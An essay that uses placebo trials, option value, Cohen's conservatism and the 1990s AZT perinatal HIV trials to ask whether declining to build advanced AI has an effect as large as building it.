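# Whether leaving things unchanged counts as a large effect: placebos, baselines and the choice to build advanced AI

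## What a placebo changes, and what it means for a choice to have an effect

Advanced AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about whether anyone should build it, and part of the disagreement is about how large an effect each choice would have. Some regard building it as an enormous intervention and not building it as leaving the world roughly unchanged. Others reply that not building it is also a decision, with consequences just as large, because it determines whether people ever get the cures or suffer the catastrophe that such AI could bring.

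Two comparisons from the debate show that the sides disagree about whether declining to build superintelligence is safe. One likens building it to Russian roulette. A person who declines to play is unharmed, so anyone who accepts the comparison has already accepted that there is a safe alternative. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects this comparison and proposes risky surgery instead, for a condition that will kill the patient if nobody operates.

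Someone who thinks that not building advanced AI has little effect might compare it with giving a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient. Neither side's case depends on this comparison, but it is a useful illustration because medical researchers have had to work out what a placebo changes. For decades, many of them overstated its effect by comparing placebo patients with the wrong baseline.

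### Options, baselines and effects

An option is a course of action open to someone making a decision, including doing nothing. A baseline is the state or course of events to which we compare an option's outcome. An effect is the difference between the outcome and the baseline, so it has no size until someone specifies the baseline.

Suppose a woman with a headache takes a pill at noon, and by two o'clock the headache is gone. That is a before-and-after change, the difference between how things were before a choice and how they are later, whatever caused it. But if the headache would have gone by two anyway, the pill had no effect compared with taking nothing. And if she also had a pill in the drawer that works in ten minutes, taking the first pill instead left her in pain for nearly two hours longer.

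The no-change option means not introducing the new thing, such as giving a placebo or not building advanced AI. The name describes only what the decider does, and the situation may still change afterward. For example, a patient given a placebo may die within the week.

The ideal way to measure a choice's effect would be to compare two worlds that differ only in that choice. *The Elastic Ruler* (Glackin, 2025), a paper in the philosophy of medicine, gives the example of a patient with leukaemia in a world where people pray for remission and in one where they do not. Nobody can observe both worlds, because the same patient cannot be both treated and untreated over the same weeks, so researchers compare groups of patients instead.

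### The placebo trial and its arms

In a randomised placebo-controlled trial, researchers recruit people with the same condition and randomly assign each of them to one of two groups, or arms. One arm receives the treatment. The other receives a placebo, which looks the same but lacks the active part. This is typically a lactose tablet if the treatment is a pill, or a switched-off machine if it is electrical stimulation. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff know who has which. The researchers then measure the same outcome in both arms and calculate the difference. Because assignment is random, the arms should be alike on average in age, severity and everything else, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the treatment had an effect.

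The control patients get a dummy pill rather than nothing because being treated might itself change how people feel or what they report. Any pill comes with a doctor's attention and the expectation of relief. Researchers give both groups the same ritual so they can isolate what the ingredient adds. As Glackin points out, this makes a drug's efficacy relative. A drug works if patients do better on it than on a placebo, though most patients with most ailments would recover on either.

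A disease has a natural history, the course it takes when nobody treats it. Colds clear up, back pain comes and goes, and some cancers spread. Patients in the placebo arm therefore change a good deal during a trial. Some recover and some die, and much of this would have happened without the tablet.

Measurements can also change because of regression to the mean, which is the tendency of extreme measurements to be closer to the average when repeated. Suppose a man's back pain varies between 4 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and he sees a doctor and qualifies for a trial in a week when it is 8. A few weeks later it will probably be lower, whatever he took. In *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials*, Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2009) describe an example. In three of four trials on high blood pressure, researchers had observed their patients for four to eight weeks before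 allocating them to groups. Readings that were high only by chance had time to fall, and the changes after that were very small.

With two arms, nobody can tell how much of the change in the placebo arm is due to the placebo. For that, a trial needs a third arm of patients who get neither the drug nor the dummy. The gap between the placebo arm and the untreated arm is then the effect of the placebo, and the gap between the drug arm and the placebo arm is the effect of the active ingredient. (This assumes that the two simply add up, which Glackin considers doubtful.)

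Krogsbøll and colleagues pooled 37 trials of this three-armed kind, covering 2,900 patients and eight conditions, including depression, nausea, chronic pain and insomnia. They measured change in standard deviations, dividing each change by the usual spread among patients, so that they could combine measures as different as pain scores and cigarettes smoked. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large. Untreated patients improved by 0.24 from the start of the trial to the end, patients on placebo by 0.44, and patients on active treatment by 1.01.

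So a researcher who looked only at the placebo arm would have credited the placebo with an improvement of 0.44, although untreated patients improved by more than half that much. The share of improvement that occurs without treatment also varies by condition. People with insomnia did not improve at all without treatment and improved by 0.31 on placebo. People with acute pain improved slightly more without treatment (0.53) than with a placebo (0.48), though this comes from only five small trials. Most of the active treatments were psychological or physical, such as hypnosis and acupuncture, and only five trials tested drugs, so the proportions may not hold for medicine in general.

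People often mistake the whole change in a placebo arm for the effect of the placebo. In 2008, Krogsbøll and colleagues searched the website of the medical journal *BMJ* for the phrase "placebo effect" and found this mistake in 90 per cent of the articles, and in an obituary.

Trials with an untreated arm are scarce in some fields, mostly for ethical reasons. Nomura, Shimomura and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo versus no treatment for people with schizophrenia*, screened more than 6,000 records and found three trials that made this comparison, all from 1956 and 1957. For similar ethical reasons, many trials give the control group the standard treatment instead of a placebo. "No treatment" usually means observation, or the same basic care that everyone else in the trial receives.

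### How much placebos do against no treatment

The belief that placebos are powerful comes in large part from a 1955 article by the American physician Henry Beecher, who reported that they gave real relief in about 35 per cent of cases. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001), in *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, objected that Beecher, like most later writers, had measured improvement from the patients' condition at the start of the trial. The 35 per cent figure therefore reflects the natural course of the illness and regression to the mean as well as any effect of the placebo.

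The two Danish researchers found 114 trials with usable data, covering 40 conditions, that had randomly assigned patients to a placebo or to no treatment. In the 32 trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient went back to smoking, placebo made no significant difference. In the 82 trials that used a scale, placebo improved outcomes that patients reported themselves by 0.36 standard deviations and objective outcomes by 0.12, which is too little to distinguish from zero. It reduced pain by 6.5 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line where patients mark how much it hurts.

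An update, *Is the placebo powerless?* (2004), added 42 new trials with usable data and found much the same. The latest version, *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions* (Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2010), is a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. It covers 202 trials and 60 conditions. With yes-or-no outcomes, patients on placebo had 7 per cent fewer bad results than untreated patients. With outcomes measured on a scale, the improvement was 0.26 when patients reported the outcome and 0.13 when an observer did, and this time the smaller figure was just distinguishable from zero. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche concluded that placebos do not in general have important clinical effects, but can influence what patients report, especially pain and nausea.

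Even the modest benefit is uncertain, because nobody can blind an untreated patient. People who know they are getting nothing may feel let down and report worse symptoms, while people given a tablet may report better ones to please the doctor. *Contextual effects*, a guide to designing such studies, lists these hazards and the risk that disappointed patients drop out. The reviewers rated only 16 of the 202 trials as having a low risk of bias. Among the pain trials in those 16, four acupuncture trials by an overlapping set of researchers found a large effect of sham needling (0.68), while three other trials found little or no effect (0.13).

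*The placebo is powerful* (2005), a reanalysis of the trials in the 2001 review, disputes the sceptical reading. It argues that the average hides the most relevant trials, which studied disorders that placebos could plausibly help and could have detected a benefit. In those trials, its analysis puts the effect of placebo close to that of the treatment.

In *Are Treatments More Effective than Placebos?*, Howick, Friedemann and colleagues (2013) used 152 of the trials in the Cochrane review to compare the benefit of placebo over no treatment with the benefit of treatment over placebo. They found no significant difference between the two for outcomes measured on scales, but for yes-or-no outcomes the benefit of treatment over placebo was clearly larger. They also doubt that untreated patients improve only through natural history, since those patients still saw therapists and received ordinary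 care. If they are right, the comparison understates what placebos do. They still agree with the Danish researchers that measuring a placebo's effect requires an untreated group, and that the early claims were exaggerated.

More recent work mostly supports the distinction between what patients report and what others can measure. Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes*, pooled 60 trials in which people knew they were taking a placebo. Compared with control groups, self-reported outcomes improved by 0.39 and objective outcomes by 0.09, with an uncertainty range for the objective outcomes that includes zero. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* separates two kinds of objective outcome. Patients on placebo did somewhat better than untreated patients in 20 trials with physical measures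 (0.22), and slightly worse in six trials with biochemical measures. One isolated result points the other way. *Potential placebo bias in current trials of delirium prevention* reports less delirium among ward and intensive-care patients given a placebo plus standard care than among those given standard care alone, and calls for three-armed trials to check this.

My reading of all this would matter more if the question were whether doctors should prescribe sugar pills.

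Estimates of "the placebo effect" can differ widely. *Placebo effects in randomized trials of pharmacological and neurostimulation interventions*, a 2024 umbrella review, puts the effect size in depression at 1.10, which is very large. The Cochrane review puts it at 0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero. The umbrella review draws on trials of drugs and brain stimulation against placebo, and it labels its schizophrenia figure a standardised mean change, which is a before-and-after measure. The Cochrane figure is the difference between placebo patients and untreated ones. Much of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from the choice of baseline.

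### An infection that kills 60 patients in 100

In a hypothetical case, an infection kills 60 of every 100 untreated patients. A cure exists that lowers this to 10. A doctor gives all 100 of her newly infected patients a placebo, and 60 of them die.

The example assumes that the placebo does nothing to the infection, and the evidence makes that a fair assumption for an outcome like death. In the Cochrane review, placebo patients had 7 per cent fewer bad results on yes-or-no outcomes recorded by observers, a difference the reviewers could not distinguish from zero. Even if that figure applied here, deaths would fall only from 60 to about 56, and the cure would still save more than ten times as many people as the placebo would.

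Did the placebo have a large effect? The answer depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Deaths at the baseline | Deaths on the placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 patients without treatment | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The same 100 patients on the cure | 10 | 60 | 50 more deaths |
| The 100 patients on the day they fell ill | 0 | 60 | 60 more deaths |

All three answers are correct. A chemist who wants to know whether the tablets are inert compares them with no treatment and finds no effect. A widow who learns that the cure was available compares the placebo with the cure, which would have saved 50 more lives. The local undertaker needs to know the total number of deaths, which is 60.

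Unlike the other figures, the 60 is a before-and-after change, so it doesn't measure what the doctor's choice caused. The same comparison gives 10 deaths for the cure. Anyone who judged treatments only by how patients changed from before to after would have to conclude that the cure left its patients worse off, even though it saved 50 of them.

The infection, not the tablet, killed all 60, and nobody can say which 50 the cure would have saved. For a single patient, the loss is a lower chance of survival. It is usually measured by expected value, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a patient's expected value is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on the placebo and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on the cure. Choosing the placebo over the cure lowers each patient's expected value by 0.5, which adds up to the same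 50 lives over 100 patients.

The doctor in the example has figures for every option because some earlier patients went untreated and others took the cure. With advanced AI there is only one world, so there is no untreated group to compare it with. Estimates of what happens if people build it, and if they do not, both rest on argument and forecast. The two comparisons from the AI debate reflect different guesses about the figure for doing nothing, which is 60 in the doctor's example. That figure is close to zero for someone who declines a game of Russian roulette, and 100 for Bostrom's patient, who has a fatal condition and refuses the surgery.

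## The view that leaving things as they are has little effect

Some people think that not building advanced AI has little effect. They see it as something like declining Russian roulette and going back to an ordinary life. Hospitals go on treating patients, ordinary software goes on improving, and everything that happens would have happened anyway. People with this view can accept that the world will keep changing. They believe that holding back adds no new cause of change, or that a future without advanced AI will stay within a range people know how to live with.

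This view can rest on arguments about causation, ignorance, the chance to change one's mind, or the worth of things that already exist. Someone can accept one of these four arguments and reject the rest.

### Withholding a treatment adds nothing

Compared with no treatment, the doctor's placebo had no effect on her infected patients. The causal argument compares every decision to hold back with the same baseline of doing nothing. Holding back is identical to that baseline, so its effect is zero whatever further research finds. By this reasoning, a company that decides not to train a powerful model has had no effect on the world. If someone later dies of a cancer that the model might have cured, the cause of death is the cancer and not the company's decision.

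A practical reason to measure effects against what would have happened without the person's involvement is that it reserves the word "effect" for people who did something. If an option's effects included the loss of every better alternative, everybody would have enormous effects all the time. For example, a chemist who spends her weekends reading novels would be causing whatever deaths her extra research might have prevented.

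This view is hard to apply to AI because AI will be built if nobody intervenes. Companies are already building it, and stopping them would take laws, inspectors and probably treaties. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory developing ever stronger AI and uses the path it follows without regulation as his benchmark. A pause departs from that path, so in his model it is like the drug being tested, and full-speed development is the placebo it is compared with.

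A defender can answer that the baseline depends on who is deciding. For an engineer who turns down a job at an AI company, the baseline is the world without her work, and refusing leaves that world as it was. The same reasoning holds for humanity as a whole, if we imagine it as a single agent that either builds advanced AI or doesn't. But a parliament voting on a ban would have to intervene to get the outcome that the defender describes as doing nothing.

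Even for the engineer, the argument shows less than people sometimes think. We can't tell from an effect of zero whether going untreated is good, and for the infected patients it was terrible.

### An untested drug can do more things than a placebo

Suppose a doctor offers a patient either a lactose tablet or a compound that nobody has given to a human before. The patient knows roughly what the lactose will do. The compound might cure him, do nothing, damage his liver or kill him.

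Suppose the patient can expect to live about ten more years. On lactose, he has an even chance of living nine years or eleven. On the compound, he has an even chance of dying at once or living twenty years. Both options average ten years, so their expected values are equal if every year counts the same, and the average effect of each, compared with the ten years he expected, is zero. But their spreads differ, because lactose will leave him one year above or below that average and the compound will leave him ten years above or below it.

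The claim that a placebo has little effect can therefore also mean that the outcome will probably be close to what the patient expected anyway, whether better or worse. Someone who describes building advanced AI as the large intervention may mean that its possible outcomes are widely spread, and can say so without knowing whether the average outcome is good or bad.

A wider spread of outcomes is not in itself a reason to refuse the compound, so a patient who values every year equally should be indifferent between it and lactose. He needs some other reason to prefer lactose, such as valuing the first ten years more than the next ten. Economists often represent this with a curve that flattens as the total grows, such as the square root. The lactose is then worth (√9 + √11) ÷ 2, or about 3.16, and the compound is worth (√0 + √20) ÷ 2, or about 2.24. Five years for certain would also be worth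 about 2.24, so for this patient taking the compound is as bad as giving up half of his remaining life.

The case for caution is stronger if the averages are unequal too, and there is a general reason to expect that. A functioning system depends on many parts working together, so most ways of disturbing it make it worse. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, writes that "destruction is easier than creation", meaning that a person needs to understand much less about a car or a country to wreck it than to make it run well. Grace was arguing that even ignorant regulation would slow AI down, but the rule applies equally to releasing a new kind of mind into an economy that mostly works.

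Roughly nine in ten drug candidates that enter human trials never reach approval, although chemists designed them to help and they had already passed laboratory and animal tests. Anyone who knows only that a compound is about to enter its first human trial should therefore expect it not to be approved. Many of those candidates failed because they didn't work well enough, and companies abandoned others for commercial reasons, so the base rate shows that intended improvements usually fail to improve things, but not that they usually do damage.

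How well the system was working to begin with also matters. A healthy person has much to lose from taking a random chemical, while someone who will otherwise die this week has very little. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery relies on this point. The argument from ignorance is therefore no stronger than the judgement that the world without advanced AI is working reasonably well.

The strongest evidence against the cautious side is historical. Nobody tested industrialisation on a small group of people before it spread. It changed almost everything about how people lived, yet few who know what share of children used to die would want to undo it. An adviser in 1750 who opposed changes because their effects were unknown would have opposed the steam engine, and following that advice would have done far more harm than it prevented.

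Defenders of caution reply that industrialisation came slowly and in pieces. It took generations and went town by town, so people could see the smoke and the maimed children and pass laws about them. The machines also left decisions with human beings. An army with rifles still needs soldiers who are willing to fire them, and soldiers can mutiny. AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work might need no such cooperation. I find the reply convincing if advanced AI arrives suddenly and much less so if it arrives gradually, in which case the history of earlier technologies becomes a better guide. (The economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Scott Alexander have argued about what uncertainty this deep should lead people to do.)

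### Waiting keeps the choice open

Sometimes people can reverse only one of two options. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Arrow and Fisher analysed this problem for natural areas, where development may destroy something whose worth nobody yet knows. They found that leaving the land alone has extra value when planners expect to learn more later. They called this quasi-option value, and the looser term "option value" is common outside their field.

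For example, a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, and the dam would be permanent. The dam yields benefits worth 6 in each decade. The wild valley is worth 5 in the first decade. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 10, if a rare plant there yields a medicine, or 0, if it doesn't. The government will know which before the second decade begins.

| Plan | First decade | Second decade, on average | Total |
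|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Never build | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Wait, then build whatever the news | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Wait, then build only if the plant is useless | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The 8 in the last row is the average of 10 (the plant is valuable and the valley stays wild) and 6 (the plant is useless and the dam is built).

On average the dam beats the valley in both decades, so a government that had to fix its whole plan today would build at once. A government that can wait for the news gets 13 instead of 12. The option value is 2, the difference between the two plans that wait and may build, because those plans differ only in whether the government uses what it has learned. A large enough gain from building early can outweigh the option value. If the dam were worth 8 in the first decade, building now would total 14, which is more than the 13 from waiting.

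If people don't build advanced AI this decade, they can still build it in the next, but once they have built it they may be unable to go back. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available by then. Human extinction would meet this definition, as would AI that people could no longer shut down.

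Waiting helps in the valley only because the news arrives. Gan argues similarly that extra time before advanced AI helps only if safety research uses it to make AI safer. His numerical scenario draws on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and begins once AI can fully automate software engineering. A laboratory that proceeds at full speed from there reaches AI that dominates the top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of permanently losing control. The laboratory could instead spend the first months on safety research alone and then follow the original development path. If that research is productive enough, the risk falls to 8 per cent and no milestone arrives more than a year late. If it is unproductive, keeping the risk that low could require years of delay.

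Waiting also has more effect than leaving a valley alone. Gan separates the risk of moving to a stronger model from the risk of keeping the current one in use. A pause removes the first risk while it lasts, but the second keeps accumulating every month.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) analyses a milder version of this decision, comparing three ways a business can respond to fast-improving AI: deploy it now, wait, or run a limited pilot. A company that waits keeps its options but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot takes resources, but the company learns from it and can still decline to deploy. This suggests that building advanced AI carefully might preserve the choice better than not building it. But according to the paper, an option is real only if its holder has a credible right to use it later, a bounded possible loss and a meaningful decision still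 to make. A country whose rival builds superintelligence in the meantime no longer has that decision to make, and it is hard to see how anyone would bound the losses from a pilot of superintelligence.

In the valley example, the same government is there in both decades, but many of the people alive now will die before a long delay ends. This difference matters more than any of the points above. Somebody who dies in 2032 of a disease that advanced AI would have cured in 2031 cannot use the option in 2040.

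Grace gives two examples of how deadly inaction can be, though she collected them to show that societies often leave valuable technologies undeveloped. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. In 1930 bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans. Nobody knows how many of these people faster work would have saved, but for them the harm from delay was permanent.

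This objection seems correct to me, but it shows only that waiting is not automatically the better choice. Both courses involve irreversible losses, so the choice depends on how large and how probable those losses are. Supporters of delay can still point out that extinction would kill everyone alive, including the people a cure might have saved, and prevent all later generations. Grace adds that narrower AI might deliver much of the medicine without the danger.

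People disagree about whether a delay would end. Grace finds it so implausible that a halt in AI research would become permanent that she struggles to argue against the idea. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* takes the worry seriously. It points out that demands for strict regulation have grown as AI has become more capable, and that a temporary pause could end up having the same effect as an indefinite one. If that is likely, a pause gives up some of the flexibility it was meant to preserve.

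### Keeping what already exists

The arguments from ignorance and reversibility would lose their force if everyone knew that the new thing would be better. But in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. This differs from status quo bias, which favours the current state of affairs whether or not it is good.

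*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo had carved it from a unique material, and could later have destroyed it to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. If all that matters is the amount of beauty in the world, he should have done so. Cohen thinks this treats the *David* as a mere container for beauty, when the statue has what he calls "particular value", meaning that it matters as the particular valuable thing it is.

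Things can also have personal value, which comes from their relation to someone. A bride may keep her wedding dress although she could afford a finer one, and a family may keep an arthritic old dog even when a friend offers a livelier puppy. Finally, Cohen holds that people should accept some things as given and not treat everything as material to improve.

He did not think the bias was absolute. He held that it can be right to accept a much better replacement, though with regret for what is lost, and that justice always comes first. He also declined to say how much weight the bias should have in practice. The blogger Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes him asking readers of an earlier version not to expect an answer, and partly disagrees with him about it.

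Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, tries to express the bias in numbers and finds a problem. Suppose the existing statue is worth 10, plus 3 because it already exists. A new statue worth 12 falls short of that total of 13, so the sculptor should keep the old one. But if he replaces it anyway, the new statue gets the same bonus and is worth 15. People who were right to oppose the replacement would then have to be glad it happened. Bader suggests that Cohen would do better to treat existence as giving things a status others must respect than as adding to their value.

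*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley 2024) instead appeals to the attachment people form to the things that make up their lives, which makes losing those things hurt. Nobody is yet attached to the replacement, which explains why it gets no extra value in advance. Quigley thinks the attachment is also partly justified, because someone who keeps trading up will probably be less content than someone who enjoys what they have. In the case of AI, this argument would give people alive today a reason to resist having their world replaced. Their grandchildren would have a weaker reason, because they would have grown up attached to whatever came next.

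Philosophers also dispute whether the examples support Cohen. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) argues that more ordinary theories of value can explain our judgements about his cases, but then proposes a case that does favour him. In one possible history, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment, while in another the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. If past and future are both endless, the thing exists for equally long in each, yet someone with Cohen's attitude will prefer the history without the destruction. Quigley doubts that such an abstract preference could explain how strongly people feel about the things they love.

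For AI, the most damaging objection is that doing nothing does not conserve people. Pugh and colleagues imagine a man, Edward, whose father died at 72 with much left undone. Edward takes a drug that stops him ageing and gives him thirty more years. If human lives are among the valuable things that exist, the drug preserves one of them. Cohen allowed that an Oxford college could change a good deal and remain what it is, and repairing a human body seems similar. A conservative of this kind should therefore want the cures that advanced AI might bring.

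Cohen can want the cures and still refuse to risk everything else to get them. A curator who restores a fading painting is not obliged to try a method that might burn down the museum. This answer works only if there is a safer way to get the cures, and whether they require advanced AI is a question about medicine and computing that Cohen's philosophy cannot settle. His argument is most distinctive against people who would be content to see better minds replace humanity. He would count the loss of the existing people as a loss, however good their replacements were.

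### How opponents of building use these arguments

Few people who campaign against advanced AI say outright that stopping it would have little effect. Grace thinks even a short delay could do a great deal. A one-year delay gives each of the world's eight billion people a year to improve matters, and only a tiny part of that time has to go to something useful. Politics and public opinion can also shift within the year. This is the reasoning behind option value, which treats waiting as productive.

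Grace takes from the argument about ignorance a rule for people who have not thought very hard. Some actions are good on almost any view of the world, while others are good only if a particular elaborate theory is right, and terrible if it is wrong. She puts slowing a dangerous technology in the first group and racing a rival to build it in the second. She also argues that restraint is ordinary. Societies have slowed or avoided nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research, often without any world government to enforce it. She tentatively guesses that some attempt to slow AI would be good, and she mainly wants people to consider it.

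Holding back from building advanced AI is less obviously safe when someone else may build it. Grace models this as a simple two-player game. Each player who builds loses 1, and if anyone builds there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each player loses 10. If there is no disaster, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. When neither builds, both get 0. When only one builds, the builder can expect −1 and the other player −10. When both build, each can expect −6. Each player therefore does best by doing what the other does. With these numbers, not building is a safe default only for players who trust each other not to build.

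Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, comes closest to treating a decision not to build AGI as the safe default. He argues that the rational course is not to build AGI until people are far more confident that it is safe, and meanwhile to develop AI tools that don't combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. As evidence that restraint is possible, he cites the treaties against biological weapons, nuclear tests in the atmosphere and nuclear weapons in orbit, scientists' 1970s pause in genetic engineering research, and the bans on human cloning.

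Sharpe acknowledges that these precedents have limits. Nuclear testing moved underground, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme. Atmospheric tests and germ warfare also offered little profit, whereas the rewards for building AGI could be enormous. Inspectors would also find it much harder to detect a breach of an AGI pause. He doesn't think an immediate pause is feasible or quite warranted yet. He would rather governments agree now on the warning signs that would trigger one.

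In the comments on Sharpe's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that a pause by the United States alone could increase the danger by letting China close the gap. A tight race would then leave both countries less time for safety at the most dangerous stage. Another commenter, writing as Larks, replied that China might respond by pausing too, or might slow down anyway because it had been copying the leader. Shulman accepted that this could happen but thought the gap would still narrow on balance. If he is right, a country that stops alone is choosing a different and possibly worse treatment rather than no treatment.

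Not all opponents rely on caution under uncertainty. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid an action that might cause serious harm until they have shown it to be safe. The page opposes building superintelligence on the current path on the grounds that it would very probably kill everyone, but favors building it someday. This argument requires a high probability of disaster, but not the claim that the world without AI is fine.

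Other opponents describe deploying AGI as an act of aggression. If it might kill everybody, its makers are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, and offering those people a share of the benefits doesn't change that. One version of the argument compares this to drugging a short-sighted stranger and operating on his eyes, which gives him a grievance even if he wakes up with perfect sight. AGI that did exactly what its makers wanted could still impose their values on everyone else, and governments that foresaw this might attack first. People who decline to build AGI seem to do nothing comparable to anyone. This adds a moral argument to the causal one, since many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

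Neither building AGI nor banning it would have everyone's consent. Nobody asked the whole world before introducing the steam engine or the internet, and a rule against changing strangers' lives without their agreement would have forbidden both. A worldwide ban on AGI would bind people who never agreed to it, including patients who would gladly have accepted the risk for a chance of a cure.

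## The view that declining to act has effects as large as acting

Some people think that not building advanced AI matters as much as building it, because some patients would accept the risk of building it for a chance of a cure. If the two choices lead to very different worlds, choosing either world means giving up the other, and the difference between them is equally large whichever is chosen.

If B is the expected value of building and N the expected value of not building, the effect of building compared with not building is B − N. The effect of not building compared with building is N − B, which has the same size and the opposite sign. The infected patients have a 0.9 chance of surviving on the cure and a 0.4 chance on the placebo, so the difference is 0.5 whichever option is compared with the other. The options still have different opportunity costs, meaning the value of the best available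 alternative that a choice gives up. The opportunity cost is 0.9 for the placebo and 0.4 for the cure.

Everyone accepts the subtraction, but someone who thinks doing nothing has little effect would say the other option is the wrong thing to subtract. Suppose, though, that the hospital has fitted every bed with a pump that delivers the cure at midnight unless the doctor switches it off. She still chooses between the same two outcomes, but now her patients get the cure if she does nothing.

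### The AZT trials

In the 1990s, medical researchers and their critics had this argument about real patients. A pregnant woman with HIV can pass the virus to her child in the womb, during birth or through breastfeeding. Researchers in the United States and France tested whether the antiviral drug AZT, also called zidovudine, would prevent this. Women in the treatment group took it five times a day during pregnancy and received it through a drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The other women and babies got a placebo. According to *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1 with zidovudine* (1994), 13 of 180 babies in the AZT group and 40 of 183 in the placebo group had HIV. The researchers estimated the infection rates at 18 months as 8.3 per cent with AZT and 25.5 per cent with the placebo, a reduction of about two thirds. They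 ended the trial early, and American health officials soon recommended the treatment.

It cost about $800 per woman, far more than most countries with many infected mothers could pay. In June 1994, participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that placebo-controlled trials were the best way to get quick and valid results on cheaper versions.

Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, two doctors at the advocacy group Public Citizen, objected in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission* (1997). They had found 16 such trials in developing countries, 15 of which left some or all of the women without antiviral drugs, and they predicted hundreds of preventable infections. In a letter to the US health secretary, Public Citizen warned that as many as 1,002 babies would die because of nine trials her department was funding.

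Lurie and Wolfe wanted cheaper treatments as much as the researchers did, and they said the only disagreement was over the comparison group. The researchers were asking whether a short course of AZT was better than nothing. Lurie and Wolfe thought the researchers should give the control group the long course and ask whether the short course was as good.

Angell's *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared the trials to the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor black men with syphilis to see how the disease progressed, and left them untreated even after penicillin became widely available. Defenders of that study had argued that the men would probably have gone without treatment anyway, so the investigators were only observing what would have happened. Angell saw the same argument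 in the defence of the AZT trials. She pointed out that the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for research on people, entitled every patient in a trial to the best proven treatment, wherever they lived. *Tuskegee Redux?*, in *The Wilson Quarterly*, summarises criticism by the historian David Rothman, who noted that in the United States the control group would have received the proven course of treatment.

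Harold Varmus and David Satcher ran the U.S. National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which sponsored many of the trials. In *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries* (1997), they called the comparison with Tuskegee unfair. They argued that the long course cost more than the host countries could afford and had not been shown to work under conditions there. A placebo group, they said, would give those countries a definite answer about whether the short course was safe and effective. They agreed that it would be wrong to use poor people to test drugs meant only for rich countries. According to Columbia University, supporters also argued that the host countries had asked for the trials and that review boards had vetted them.

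The critics' baseline was the treatment the researchers could have given the women, while the defenders' baseline was the care the women would have received if nobody had run a trial. That care included no drug to prevent transmission.

The first results came from Bangkok in 1998, in CDC's *Administration of Zidovudine During Late Pregnancy and Delivery*. Researchers had randomly assigned 397 women to a placebo or to a short course costing $50, which the women typically took for 25 days before labour and then during it. An estimated 9.2 per cent of babies in the AZT group acquired HIV, compared with 18.6 per cent in the placebo group. The effect of giving a woman the placebo depends on the baseline:

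| Baseline | Infections per 100 babies at the baseline | Infections per 100 babies on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The care available without a trial | 18.6 | 18.6 | 0 |
| The short course | 9.2 | 18.6 | 9.4 more |
| The long course | About 6 | 18.6 | About 13 more |

The top row assumes that the placebo and the extra attention did not affect the number of infections. The bottom row assumes that the long course would have cut transmission in Bangkok by as much as it did in the earlier trial. On that assumption, about 24 babies in the whole Bangkok trial would have acquired HIV if every woman had taken the long course, compared with the 52 who actually did. The title of Public Citizen's *Dozens of Thai Infants Needlessly Infected with HIV* (1998) is therefore about right, given the baseline the group chose.

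The researchers had a good scientific reason for a placebo group. CDC reported that in 1993 and 1994, untreated women in the same two hospitals had passed on the virus in 24.2 per cent of births, and nobody knew why the rate had since fallen to 18.6 per cent. If the researchers had given every woman the short course and it had no effect, they would have seen a rate of about 18.6 per cent, compared it with the earlier 24.2, and might have concluded that the drug helped.

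Public Citizen answered that the researchers should already have known a shorter course worked. In the original trial, women who took AZT for an average of seven weeks before delivery passed on HIV 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22.9 per cent for women on placebo. But the women on AZT also received the drip during labour, and their babies were treated for six weeks, so the result was weaker evidence for a course of a few weeks without either.

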